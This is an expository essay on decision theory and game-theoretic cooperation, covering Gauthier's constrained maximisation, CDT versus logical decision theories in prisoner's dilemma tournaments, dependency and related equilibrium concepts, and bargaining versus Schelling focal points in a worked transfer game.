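Gauthier begins with players who can see each other's dispositions perfectly. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes two opposing arguments that Gauthier considers. The first is that a straightforward maximiser does better than a constrained maximiser if her partner follows the joint plan, because she can exploit him, and no worse if he doesn't. The second is that her partner won't follow the plan if he sees that she is a straightforward maximiser, so she never gets the chance to exploit him. Gauthier accepts the second argument because the first treats the partner's behaviour as independent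 of her disposition. This disagreement resembles the dispute over twins, but a CDT agent can agree with Gauthier here because a visible disposition causally affects how others behave.

### Is it enough to look constrained?

Real people are at best "translucent", as Gauthier puts it, which means that others can partly read them. To see how much this matters, take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose a share *r* of the population is constrained. Two constrained players recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained player with probability *q*. On average,

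- a constrained player gets 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*;
- a straightforward maximiser gets 1 + 4*rq*.

The constrained player does better if *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*), where *p* is how often constrained players recognise each other, *q* is how often others fool them, and *r* is the fraction of the population that is constrained. The ratio *p*/*q* has to be above 2.5 if half the population is constrained, and above 6.5 if only a tenth is. Even when almost everyone is constrained, it has to be above 2.

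An obvious objection is that a player only needs to look constrained. Someone who could fake it perfectly would score 5 points against every constrained player willing to cooperate, and the formula shows that constrained players would then do worse than the fakers. If half the population is constrained and *p* is 80%, constrained players average 1.7 points and straightforward maximisers 1.4 when *q* is 20%. If better acting raises *q* to 40%, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8.

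Gauthier's conclusion therefore depends on how hard it is to fake a disposition. The economist Robert Frank has argued that emotions are visible and hard to fake. Bachi and colleagues cite his finding that people could predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma quite accurately after half an hour together, but did worse after only ten minutes. Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public. But Gauthier's argument gives a skilled liar no reason to constrain himself with people who can't see through him.

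Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation and for limits on how translucent people can be, but still finds the argument defective. According to Franssen, it arguably works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above has a similar weakness, because it takes *r* as given. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, *r* depends on those choices. In a population of straightforward maximisers, the first person to become constrained has no one to cooperate with and occasionally gets cheated, so the population can stay as it is indefinitely.

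The second step, from acquiring the disposition to acting on it, has troubled philosophers more. Suppose somebody offers you a million dollars to take a pill that will make you give your car away the next time you hear a certain song. Taking the pill makes sense, but it doesn't follow that giving away the car makes sense once you have the money and hear the song. A CDT agent would say the same about keeping a promise after the partner has paid. If the disposition leaves the agent no choice, the agent has bound itself, as in the previous section, and the question doesn't arise. If it does leave a choice, a defender of Gauthier needs something like UDT to explain why keeping the promise is rational. Gauthier later stopped describing rational cooperation as a constraint on maximising.

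### CDT agents in a crowd

Dai posed a problem in which no agent can tell which decision theory its opponent uses, and Yudkowsky (2016) discusses it in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament*. ("LDT" stands for logical decision theories, Yudkowsky's name for a family that includes FDT and UDT.) Most of the population are noncausal agents whose choices are so closely linked that they all do the same thing. A share *f* are CDT agents. Everyone plays one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against random opponents.

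With the same payoffs as before, a linked agent who cooperates expects 3 × (1 − *f*) points, because the other linked agents cooperate and the CDT agents don't. If she defects, the other linked agents do too, and she gets 1. She therefore cooperates as long as 3 × (1 − *f*) is more than 1, or fewer than two thirds of the players are CDT agents. The CDT agents defect against everybody and average 5 − 4*f*.

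| Share of CDT agents | Linked agents' average | CDT agents' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |

As long as the linked agents cooperate, the CDT agents are ahead by 2 − *f* points. This is the worst case of Gauthier's problem, where constrained players always cooperate with each other (*p* = 1) and others always fool them (*q* = 1).

The result is awkward for the noncausal side, which often argues that CDT agents would want to stop using their own theory, because these CDT agents wouldn't. The problem is clearer in a three-player version, where a designer can enter one AI in a contest with two linked AIs. The linked AIs will read the newcomer's code but won't know, in any given game, whether they are facing it or each other. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator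 gets nothing. The linked AIs expect 2.5 from cooperating even if the newcomer defects, so they cooperate. A CDT entry then gets 6 and a linked entry gets 5, so even a designer who favours a noncausal theory should enter a CDT agent.

Yudkowsky's first reply is that the advantage doesn't come from CDT as such. An agent called LDT-Prime, which uses a slightly different noncausal algorithm and doesn't see its choice as linked to the others', would also defect and score just as well, and it would do better than CDT on other problems. This seems right, but it only helps an agent that already differs from the linked agents. If one of the linked agents reasons that it should become LDT-Prime, the others will reason the same way, and they will all defect.

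Yudkowsky's second reply is that the contest is unfair. In one example, a perfect predictor has already bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up a $20 bill lying in the street. An LDT agent leaves the bill alone. A CDT agent takes it and says that the same $20 was there for anyone. On Yudkowsky's view, the two agents faced different consequences for the same act, and so do the players in the tournament, because only the linked agents have opponents who mirror them. Yudkowsky concedes, however, that both problems are fair by CDT's standards, which is enough to refute the general claim that LDT does well on a strictly wider class of fair problems. The tournament also seems fairly natural, unlike the orphanage case.

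A commenter on the essay denies that the linked agents are losing. With 99 of them and one CDT agent, each linked agent gets 294 points from its 99 games by cooperating and would get 99 by defecting. The CDT agent gets 495, but that doesn't show that the linked agents made a mistake, since no choice open to them would have earned that much. If the prize went only to players who outscored the CDT agent, cooperating would be pointless, but so would every other strategy.

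This is a good answer for agents who care only about their own points, but less good if scores affect which agents exist later. If successful agents leave more copies, a population that starts with 1% CDT agents will drift towards two thirds CDT agents, at which point the linked agents stop cooperating and everyone gets 1 point. Linked agents who cared about this might defect from the start to keep the CDT agents from spreading.

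Another reply is that small groups always have this advantage. Suppose all the agents are noncausal, but a few wake up in red rooms and the rest in blue ones. Those in red rooms might reason that they could defect together without changing what the majority does. But the comparison isn't exact, because being in the minority doesn't help linked agents against a CDT majority. They earn less than the CDT agents if they cooperate, and the same if they defect.

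Much of the problem goes away if linked agents have some ability to tell which kind of agent they are facing. In a population split equally between the two kinds, linked agents who never mistake each other for CDT agents would do as well as the CDT agents if they could recognize a CDT agent 60% of the time and defect against it. If there were very few CDT agents, linked agents would need to recognize them only slightly more than half the time.

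If agents can't detect who uses CDT, the CDT agents also affect the deals that everyone else can make. In the transfer game, suppose a share *f* of the Alices and of the Bobs are CDT agents and the rest are perfect twins. Each twin's influence over a random partner is then 1 − *f*, and the twins will keep any deal with *x* between 1/(1 − *f*) and 5 × (1 − *f*) dollars. With 25% CDT agents, *x* must be between $1.33 and $3.75. At 40%, the twins will no longer keep the $3 deal, and above about 55% they won't keep any deal.

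## Which outcomes are in equilibrium?

Finnveden's test for keeping a deal takes each player's influence as given. An equilibrium concept also requires the players' beliefs to fit what players with those beliefs would do. Suppose Alice and Bob both keep the $2.25 deal because each thinks the other is 75% likely to keep it if they do. If each knows the other reasons this way, 75% is too low, because both will certainly keep it.

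### Why Nash equilibrium doesn't fit

The $3 deal is not a Nash equilibrium, because Alice would do better to keep her dollar if Bob still sent the $3. But an EDT agent who regards Bob as her twin would consider that outcome very unlikely, because keeping her dollar would be strong evidence that he had sent nothing.

The economist Robert Aumann's "correlated equilibrium" doesn't solve this problem, even though it allows the players' acts to be correlated. A mediator picks a combination of acts at random and privately tells each player its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. A player who considers disobeying still treats the other's act as fixed, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and no money changes hands in the transfer game.

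### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, changes the comparison. We start with a joint probability distribution *p* over the players' acts, which both players believe. Write *p*(*b* | *a*) for the probability that Bob does *b* given that Alice does *a*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) for her payoff. The value to her of doing *a* is then

U(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*),

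where the sum runs over all of Bob's acts. We define the value of Bob's acts in the same way. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act with a positive probability is worth at least as much to the player who does it as any other act that player has. If the players' acts are independent, *p*(*b* | *a*) is the same for every *a*, and this becomes the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

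If Alice is certain to pay, the probability that Bob sends money given that she doesn't pay is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Spohn solves this with a sequence of distributions that converges to *p*, each of which gives every combination of acts positive probability. We calculate the value of each act along the sequence and compare the limits.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. To show that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, we can start with these probabilities:

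| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 98.98% | 0.01% |
| **First player defects** | 0.01% | 1% |

1. If the first player cooperates, the second almost certainly does too, so cooperating is worth just under 2.
2. If the first player defects, the second defects with a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%. Defecting is worth about 1.02.
3. Now replace the 1% with 1/*r* and each 0.01% with 1/*r*², and let *r* grow. The probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, the value of cooperating approaches 2, and the value of defecting approaches 1.
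4. In the limit, both players always cooperate, and cooperating is worth more than defecting. The table is symmetric, so this holds for both of them.

Only the limit is an equilibrium, since under the distribution in the table the players sometimes defect even though defecting is worth less.

The result depends on our assumption about the rare defections. If a defector usually met a cooperator, defecting would be worth nearly 3 and the proof would fail. The payoffs don't determine which assumption is right. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, supported by the belief that anyone who cooperated would meet a defector.

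There are many equilibria between these two. In equilibrium, a player who might take either act must expect the same payoff from both. A player always loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 points if the other player cooperates, so the two acts are equally good only if the player's influence is exactly 0.5. For example, the players might both cooperate with probability 37.5%, both defect with probability 37.5%, and each be the lone defector with probability 12.5%. Each player then expects 1.5 points from either act.

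Some equilibria favor one player even though the game is symmetric. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: both cooperate, both defect, or only the first player cooperates. The first player expects 1 point from either act and the second expects 2, so neither has a reason to change.

Two choices can be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither causes the other. Spohn uses this point to defend the idea, which he admits looks like "causal nonsense" because it seems to require each choice to cause the other. In the prison story, the two criminals may have come to think alike after years of working together, and they can still believe that they think alike after the police separate them. Treutlein adds that similar agents' choices could be correlated even if the agents had never interacted.

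Spohn prefers this account to the simpler principle that people in the same situation act the same way, partly because it's hard to see how to apply that principle when their situations differ. A dependency equilibrium doesn't require the players to have the same acts or payoffs, so we can look for one in the transfer game.

### How many deals qualify?

Spohn proves that a pair of definite acts in a two-player game is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. To construct the players' beliefs, we make the pair almost certain and assume that if either player does something else, the other behaves as in the Nash equilibrium. Deviating then gives a player at most their Nash payoff, so neither has a reason to do it.

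The Nash equilibrium of the transfer game gives Alice and Bob nothing. Any deal with *x* between $1 and $5 is at least as good for both, so all these deals are dependency equilibria. In the $4 deal, for example, Alice believes that Bob would send nothing if she didn't pay, and Bob believes that she wouldn't pay if he sent any other amount.

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in a later paper also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, extend the theory to any number of players and show that no player can expect less in a dependency equilibrium than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. Alice can guarantee herself zero by keeping her dollar, and Bob can do the same by sending nothing. The only definite outcomes in equilibrium are therefore the deals from $1 to $5 and no deal at all.

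In other games, an outcome can give both players more than they can guarantee and still not be an equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues describe a game in which each player has three acts and neither can guarantee more than zero. One outcome gives each player a payoff of 2, but it is not an equilibrium because, whatever the players believe about the other acts, one of those acts is worth at least 2.5 to one of them.

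The dependency equilibria are the same deals that Alice and Bob would sign with an escrow agent, but Finnveden's test usually gave a narrower range. This is because we can support a dependency equilibrium with any beliefs that make the deal work, including the belief that each player has complete influence over the other. If we require each player to think that the other would still keep the deal half the time after a deviation, the influence is again 0.5 and the range is again $2 to $2.50. A deal is therefore a dependency equilibrium if some shared beliefs would support it, whether or not Alice and Bob hold those beliefs or have good grounds for them.

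Beliefs can also keep the players in a bad equilibrium. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are certain that their choices will differ, each expects zero from either choice, so neither has a reason to change. Mismatching is then a dependency equilibrium, although both players want to match.

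One could add a rule that players should choose a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, this leaves only the outcome where both choose high, and in the prisoner's dilemma above, only the one where both cooperate. Spohn and colleagues prove that any definite outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so the players never have to settle for an equilibrium when they could all do better. But the rule doesn't help Alice and Bob choose *x*, because every deal between $1 and $5 is Pareto-optimal. Spohn and colleagues leave the choice among such equilibria open.

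Their treatment of the ultimatum game has the same gap. In a small version, one player proposes to split $4 either equally or 3 to 1 in its own favour, and the other accepts or rejects. If they choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is the unequal division. The equal division is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks the other player would reject an unequal proposal at least a third of the time. With more possible divisions, however, every division can be an equilibrium.

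### How could players come to share the beliefs?

Alice and Bob are in a dependency equilibrium only if they hold the same joint beliefs. If Alice expects $4 and Bob plans to send $2, they aren't in equilibrium, even though each deal is a dependency equilibrium on its own. Treutlein considers the assumption of shared beliefs too restrictive unless something produces those beliefs, such as repeated interaction or players simulating each other.

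A public announcement could produce a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues point out that an adviser who publicly recommends a joint distribution should choose a dependency equilibrium, because any other recommendation would give some player a reason to ignore it. They also prove that if the players know each other's joint beliefs, and know that everyone maximises conditional expected payoffs, those beliefs must form a dependency equilibrium. For Alice and Bob, an adviser could announce any *x* from $1 to $5.

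The players might also reach an equilibrium by revising their beliefs step by step. Spohn and colleagues consider a player who starts with some joint distribution, works out which acts are best for each player under it, moves some probability towards those acts, and repeats. If the beliefs stop changing, they form a dependency equilibrium, but they may never stop. Two of the rules that Spohn and colleagues study adjust the probabilities of each player's acts separately, which can gradually remove the correlation that supports cooperation. A third avoids this by moving probability only to combinations of acts in which every player's act is a best response.

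A player could get such beliefs from experience by recording how often each combination of acts occurs, instead of only how often the other player takes each act. But each player revises alone, so unless Alice and Bob start with similar beliefs, she might settle on the $4 deal while he settles on the $2 deal.

### When players don't know each other's values

Players may also be uncertain about what the others want or can do. Game theorists model this by giving each player a "type", which specifies its values and options. Each player knows its own type and has probabilities for everyone else's. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type does what is best given those probabilities and what the other types do.

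Treutlein extends dependency equilibria to such games and similarly proves that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it specifies a definite act for each type and is at least as good for every type as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The extension also lets acts vary continuously, as bargaining over an amount of money requires. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium if its disagreement point is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but so is every other deal that is better for everyone than that point.

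Uncertainty about the other player's values can still rule out cooperation. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two players is equally likely to have either of two sets of values. A player can produce 3 units for its own values, or 2 units for each set. Suppose a player is certain that the other cooperates exactly when it does. If it cooperates, it gets 2 units from its own act and 2 from the other player's, for a total of 4. If it is selfish, it gets 3 units from its own act and another 3 if the other player shares its values, for an average of 4.5. Selfishness is better even though the players' choices are perfectly linked, because both may have the same values. With ten players, cooperation can be an equilibrium, because a larger share of all players is then expected to have the other values.

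Treutlein proves a more general theorem that allows even worse deals. The beliefs that support an outcome can include something harsher than a return to the Nash equilibrium after a deviation. In the example where Dan could attack Carol, the Nash solution with threats gave her 2.5 points, less than the 3 she would have got from mutual defection. This deal is also a dependency equilibrium if we count the use of Dan's lottery as a single act. Carol believes that Dan would attack if she defected, which would leave her with −3. Dan believes that Carol would defect if he did anything other than use the lottery, which would leave him with at most 3 instead of 4.75. These beliefs support the deal even if neither player announces a threat.

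Treutlein also proves that a dependency equilibrium must be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if the players' acts are independent. The independence must hold in every distribution in the approximating sequence, not only in the limit. If both prisoners are certain to cooperate, their acts are statistically independent, because learning that one has cooperated changes nothing. Yet mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. It is a dependency equilibrium because the prisoners' defections are correlated in the approximating distributions, even though defection has probability zero in the limit.

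### Different decision theories in one game

Dependency equilibria assume that all players maximise conditional expected payoffs. Treutlein considers adding players whose acts are independent of everyone else's. In a large population, this is equivalent to giving those players less weight, so it doesn't show what two particular agents with different theories would do.

Another proposal, the "entangled equilibrium", handles this case more directly. Each player has its own beliefs about how the other's probabilities would change if it changed its own. When each player has two possible acts, a single rate can describe these beliefs. If Alice's rate is 0.5 and she becomes 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate, she expects Bob to become 5 points more likely to cooperate. A CDT agent's rate is zero. Rates can differ between players and can depend on what both are currently doing. The players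 are in equilibrium if neither expects to gain from a small change in its own probabilities.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, let the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first player's expected payoff is 1 − *p* + 2*q*, and the second's is 1 − *q* + 2*p*. If the first player raises *p* by a small ε and expects *q* to rise by δ × ε, it expects to gain (2δ − 1) × ε. It therefore wants to cooperate more if δ is above one half and less if δ is below. If δ is two thirds for both players, the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate with certainty.

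The worked example for unequal players makes the rates depend on how differently the players are behaving. The first player's rate is 1 − (*p* − *q*)², and the second's is 1 − |*p* − *q*|. Both rates are 1 when the players behave identically and fall as they move apart, but the second player's falls faster. The first player wants to cooperate more as long as the gap between *p* and *q* is below about 0.71 (1/√2), while the second wants to only if the gap is below 0.5. There are three equilibria:

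| First player cooperates | Second player cooperates | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 0% | 0.29 | 2.41 |

In the second row, the gap is exactly 0.5, so the second player is indifferent, while the first still sees a strong enough link to keep cooperating. In both unequal equilibria, the player who stops relying on the link sooner does better, even though the game's payoffs are symmetric.

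The third equilibrium is hard to defend because the first player gets 0.29 points but could get at least 1 by always defecting. It doesn't defect more because it expects the second player to cooperate less in response, even though the second player already never cooperates. The definition requires a player's own change to be possible, but not the response that the player expects. Dependency equilibria don't have this problem, because each player gets at least as much as it can guarantee itself.

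The players' accounts also don't have to be accurate. If the second player is a CDT agent and the first has a fixed rate of two thirds, the only equilibrium is for the first to cooperate and the second to defect. The first player loses because it sees a link that the second player doesn't act on. The equilibrium concept can represent a mixed pair, but we can't use it to judge whether either player's account is reasonable. The proof that an equilibrium exists is only a sketch.

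### Expecting others to do as you do

*Evidential equilibria* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2013) also lets each player have its own expectations, but considers large changes as well as small ones. A "social projection function" specifies what a player expects the others to do for each strategy it might choose. In an evidential equilibrium, every player does what is best according to its own function. The expectations don't have to be correct, but if they are correct for the strategies the players actually choose, the equilibrium is called "consistent".

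If both prisoners expect the other to do as they do, both cooperate, and the equilibrium is consistent. If one expects to be matched and the other expects cooperation regardless, the first cooperates and the second defects. This is also an evidential equilibrium, but not a consistent one, because the first player wrongly expected to be matched. If both expect the other to defect regardless, both defect, which is the Nash equilibrium. Each case has a single solution, which depends on the functions describing the players' expectations.

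Expecting others to do as you do requires everyone to have the same acts, so Alice and Bob need some other function from their own acts to what they expect of each other. Suppose Alice expects $4 if she pays and nothing if she doesn't, while Bob expects her to pay only if he sends at least $2. She pays, he sends $2, and she gains $1 instead of the $3 she expected. This is an evidential equilibrium but not a consistent one. It would have been consistent if she had expected $2, or if their expectations had agreed on any other *x* between $1 and $5. Spohn and colleagues note that, with two players, consistent evidential equilibria are the same as dependency equilibria, apart from a technical difference in how they handle randomised strategies.

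Dhami and al-Nowaihi think that treating one's own choice as evidence of the other player's is a useful mental shortcut but not fully rational. Spohn and colleagues think it can be fully rational, because when people share a background, one person's choice is often evidence of another's.

### Equilibria based on measured similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) replaces beliefs about similarity with a measurement. Two people each submit a policy to play for them. Each policy receives a number for how different the two policies are, and then acts. An equilibrium here is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of policies. Even a CDT agent can cooperate this way, just as it could by submitting a FairBot.

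In the paper's main example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player's policy receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than the policy's threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. A player who lowers its threshold to 0.9 defects 20% of the time, which gains it 0.2 points on average. But the gap also makes the other player defect 10% of the time, which loses the first player 0.3 points on average, so it does better to keep its threshold at 1.

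With a suitable measure of difference, any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other can force on it can be an equilibrium. In the transfer game, this again means every *x* from $1 to $5. Even in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, some measures support an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues narrow down the equilibrium outcomes for symmetric games in which each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. They require a measure of difference that treats both players alike and is lowest for copies. A player must also be able to look so different that the other policy treats it like a complete stranger. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both of them. This is mainly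 because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other player's policy.

Alice can't reply by copying Bob's policy, because the transfer game isn't symmetric and she couldn't carry out the copy. The game meets the condition about fixed amounts, but the theorem rules out unequal deals only if the game is also symmetric.

### A unique answer for unequal players

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends Hofstadter's superrationality to asymmetric games, and gives each game at most one solution. It assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that this would still be true if either had chosen differently. It covers only pure strategies and assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

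To find the solution, we remove every outcome that gives a player less than it could guarantee itself. We then recalculate what each player can guarantee from the remaining outcomes, and repeat. Sometimes no outcome remains. If exactly one does, it is the equilibrium, which is always Pareto-optimal and, in symmetric games, matches Hofstadter's answer.

Suppose Bob can send only $0, $2 or $4. Alice's result comes first.

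| | Bob sends $0 | Bob sends $2 | Bob sends $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays $1** | −1, 5 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **Alice keeps her $1** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 4, −4 |

At first, each player can guarantee a payoff of $0, which rules out every outcome except the $2 deal, the $4 deal and no deal. Alice gets at least $1 in both remaining outcomes where she pays, so she can now guarantee $1 by paying. Bob can guarantee $3 by sending $2, because Alice pays in the only remaining outcome where he sends $2. The $2 deal is the only remaining outcome that gives Alice at least $1 and Bob at least $3, so it is the equilibrium.

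Bob gets three times as much as Alice because he chooses the terms of the deal, while she only chooses whether there is one. If he could also send $1.10, the same steps would select that amount instead, and she would gain 10 cents. Fourny suggests that people stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium could write contracts based on this solution, but Alice would have little reason to sign one.

The method can also fail if both players name an amount. Suppose they each name $2 or $4, and the trade happens only if they name the same amount. If Alice names $4 and Bob names $2, they argue and lose 10 cents each. If Alice names $2 and Bob names $4, they get nothing. After the first round of removals, Alice can guarantee a gain of $3 by naming $4, and Bob can guarantee the same by naming $2. No outcome gives both of them $3, so there is no equilibrium.

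## Is the outcome a bargain or a Schelling point?

With influences of 0.5, Alice and Bob would each keep any deal between $2 and $2.50, but they still have to expect the same amount. That amount could be a bargain, which reflects what each stands to gain and what each could get without the other. Or it could be a Schelling point, an outcome that people coordinate on because each expects the others to find it salient. A player who thinks it is a bargain has a reason to look for better outside options, while one who thinks it is a Schelling point has a reason to ask which number the other will think of.

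### Why treat silent cooperation as bargaining?

Treutlein studies agents who never communicate, and gives three reasons for modelling their behaviour as bargaining. One is that similar agents who want to cooperate still have to choose among possible compromises, and bargaining theory is the existing work on that choice.

A bargaining solution could also be a Schelling point itself. It follows from a few plausible conditions, so agents who look for such conditions may find the same ones. It helps that economists have already published the solution, because people are more likely to find an idea that others have found before. Treutlein describes this as a judgement about psychology, without a game-theoretic proof. The argument also concedes a lot to the Schelling point account, since the formula would then matter because others will think of it.

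The last reason is that predicting a similar agent is a lot like negotiating with one. Alice has to work out what Bob would do if she paid, while Bob is working out the same thing about her. She can't settle all her beliefs before she chooses, because some of her choices affect what she should believe. For instance, if she resolves to pay only for $2.40 or more, that may change what she should expect from Bob.

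In a rival approach, each agent rescales everyone's utilities to comparable units and maximises their sum instead of bargaining. Treutlein partly supports this by proving that, if each player's act adds separately to everyone's payoff and the trade-offs are smooth, the outcome is Pareto-optimal only when everyone maximises the same weighted sum. To see why, suppose Alice could restore one more cathedral by giving up two whales, while Bob could save three more whales by giving up one cathedral. If both did so, they would have one more whale and the same number of cathedrals.

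The theorem doesn't determine which weights the agents should use. Caspar Oesterheld had suggested choosing units in which everyone's utility has the same variance across the possible outcomes. In Treutlein's counterexample, the first of two players can give up 1 unit to give the second 3 units. The second can do nothing to help the first, and its only alternative to pursuing its own interests hurts them both. Their utilities have equal variance, so under this rule the sacrifice is a net gain of 2 and the first player should make it. But that player would be better off with no compromise, so it has no reason to take part.

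No choice of weights in a weighted sum singles out an intermediate deal in the transfer game either. Equal weights make every deal tie, and unequal weights favour the highest or lowest possible *x*, as they do for an agent choosing a policy before it knows its role. A bargaining solution, by contrast, picks an intermediate deal directly.

### Virtual bargaining

Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose that people really do reason like this. Each player works out what they would all agree to if they could talk, and then does its part. The theory has two steps:

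1. Discard any agreement that a player could exploit, meaning that the player could gain by departing from it and the other would lose as a result.
2. Of the agreements that remain, choose the one with the largest product of gains over having no agreement, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

Suppose two players get paid only if they choose the same letter. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, they get 5 each. A has the higher total payoff, but the second player would never agree to it in an open negotiation. B has the higher product of payoffs (25 against 10), so virtual bargainers choose B.

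Some of the agreements that survive the first step are not Nash equilibria. Misyak and Chater show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the players get 30 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets 10. A player who cooperates can also spend 1 point on a trap that leaves a defector with −100. In a Nash equilibrium neither player sets a trap, because leaving it out always saves a point, so both defect. But if both cooperate and set traps, they get 29 each. Either could save a point by leaving out the trap, but this wouldn't hurt the other player, so it isn't exploitation. They do better if each sets the trap only some of the time. Against a player who always cooperates and sets the trap with probability *q*, defecting yields an average of 40 − 140*q*, which is less than the 30 from cooperating when *q* is above 1/14.

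Without traps, no cooperative agreement in the prisoner's dilemma passes the first step, and Misyak and Chater say that their theory doesn't directly explain why people cooperate there. The transfer game has the same problem: whatever *x* is, Bob could send less at Alice's expense, and Alice could keep her dollar at Bob's expense, so the only agreement left is to do nothing.

Twins would need a different first step, such as keeping only the deals that pass Finnveden's test. With influences of 0.5, the second step then gives $2.25 if the players measure their gains against what they would expect to get by breaking the deal.

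### Radzvilas's objection

Radzvilas (2016), in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, objects that the second step needs a single disagreement point, which many games don't have. If the players could fall back on any of several equilibria, they have to select one of those before they can use the theory, which is itself meant to explain how players select an equilibrium.

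This does no harm in Hi-Lo, where a player who would fall back on "low" wants to agree on "high", and a player who would fall back on "high" chooses it anyway. But it can matter a lot. Suppose two players get the following payoffs if they name the same letter, and nothing otherwise:

| Letter | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| K | 7 | 4 |
| L | 4 | 7 |
| M | 1 | 3 |
| N | 3 | 1 |

With M as the disagreement point, the product of gains is 6 for K and 12 for L. With N, it is 12 for K and 6 for L. If the players assume different disagreement points, one names K, the other names L, and they get nothing.

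The transfer game can also have this problem, even though it has only one Nash equilibrium. Every deal from $1 to $5 is a dependency equilibrium, so twins who expect to cooperate in any case could have many different fallbacks in mind.

Radzvilas also shows that several agreements can tie. In one game, two players can coordinate on payoffs of 17 and 2, 2 and 17, or 5 each, and they get 1 each if they fall back on their safest options. The product of their gains over that fallback is 16 in all three cases, though most people would expect the players to choose 5 each. Nash's proof that his solution is unique doesn't apply because it assumes the players can agree on a lottery. A fair coin toss between the two lopsided outcomes would give each player 9.5 on average, but players who can't communicate have no shared coin.

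Radzvilas proposes "benefit-equilibration reasoning" instead. Each player ranks the possible agreements, and they look for one where both give up the same number of agreements they would have preferred. Getting 5 each is both players' second choice, so each gives up one agreement they prefer. In either lopsided outcome, one player gives up none and the other gives up two. The method needs no disagreement point and doesn't compare the sizes of the players' payoffs.

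However, the result depends on which agreements are on the list. Suppose Bob can send any multiple of 5 cents from $2.05 to $2.45. The middle amount is $2.25, where each player gives up four deals they would prefer. If his payment app offers only $2.10, $2.15, $2.20, $2.30 and $2.40, the middle amount is $2.20, even though neither player's preferences have changed.

Radzvilas's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games* (2016), covers both hypothetical bargaining and team reasoning, in which people ask what would be good for the group. Radzvilas argues that both approaches explain how certain kinds of people identify mutually beneficial outcomes, but that neither settles how people coordinate on them.

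### Schelling's tacit bargaining

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) starts with coordination. Two parachutists land in different places with the same map and must meet without communicating. Each needs to go where the other expects them to go. If the map shows a single bridge, they will probably both head there.

If both dislike walking, their interests also conflict, because each would prefer to meet near where they landed. But the bridge is the only "proposal" they can both see, so the one who landed farther away has to walk farther, even though the other hasn't outbargained them. A salient place needs to be prominent and preferably unique, and what counts as prominent depends on the people involved. Schelling notes that ordinary people lost in a circular area may go to its centre, but only mathematicians would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

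Schelling argues that focal points matter even when people can talk. In most negotiations, both sides would accept any of a range of outcomes rather than no deal, and each knows this about the other, so either could be pushed further. The talks end at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat, and something has to set that point apart from the alternatives. It might be a round number, a river, an earlier settlement or a mediator's suggestion. Someone demanding 60% can drop to 50% and hold firm there, but if they drop to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep conceding.

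Schelling (1958), in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, adds an argument about deadlines. Suppose two people have until midnight to agree on a division, and both can change their offers equally fast. If they haven't agreed by the last moment when offers can be made, each must make a final offer without seeing the other's, so their open negotiation ends in a silent guessing game. Either can force this by refusing every earlier offer. So if both know how the guessing game would end, and it would end efficiently, neither will accept less during the talks than the game would give them.

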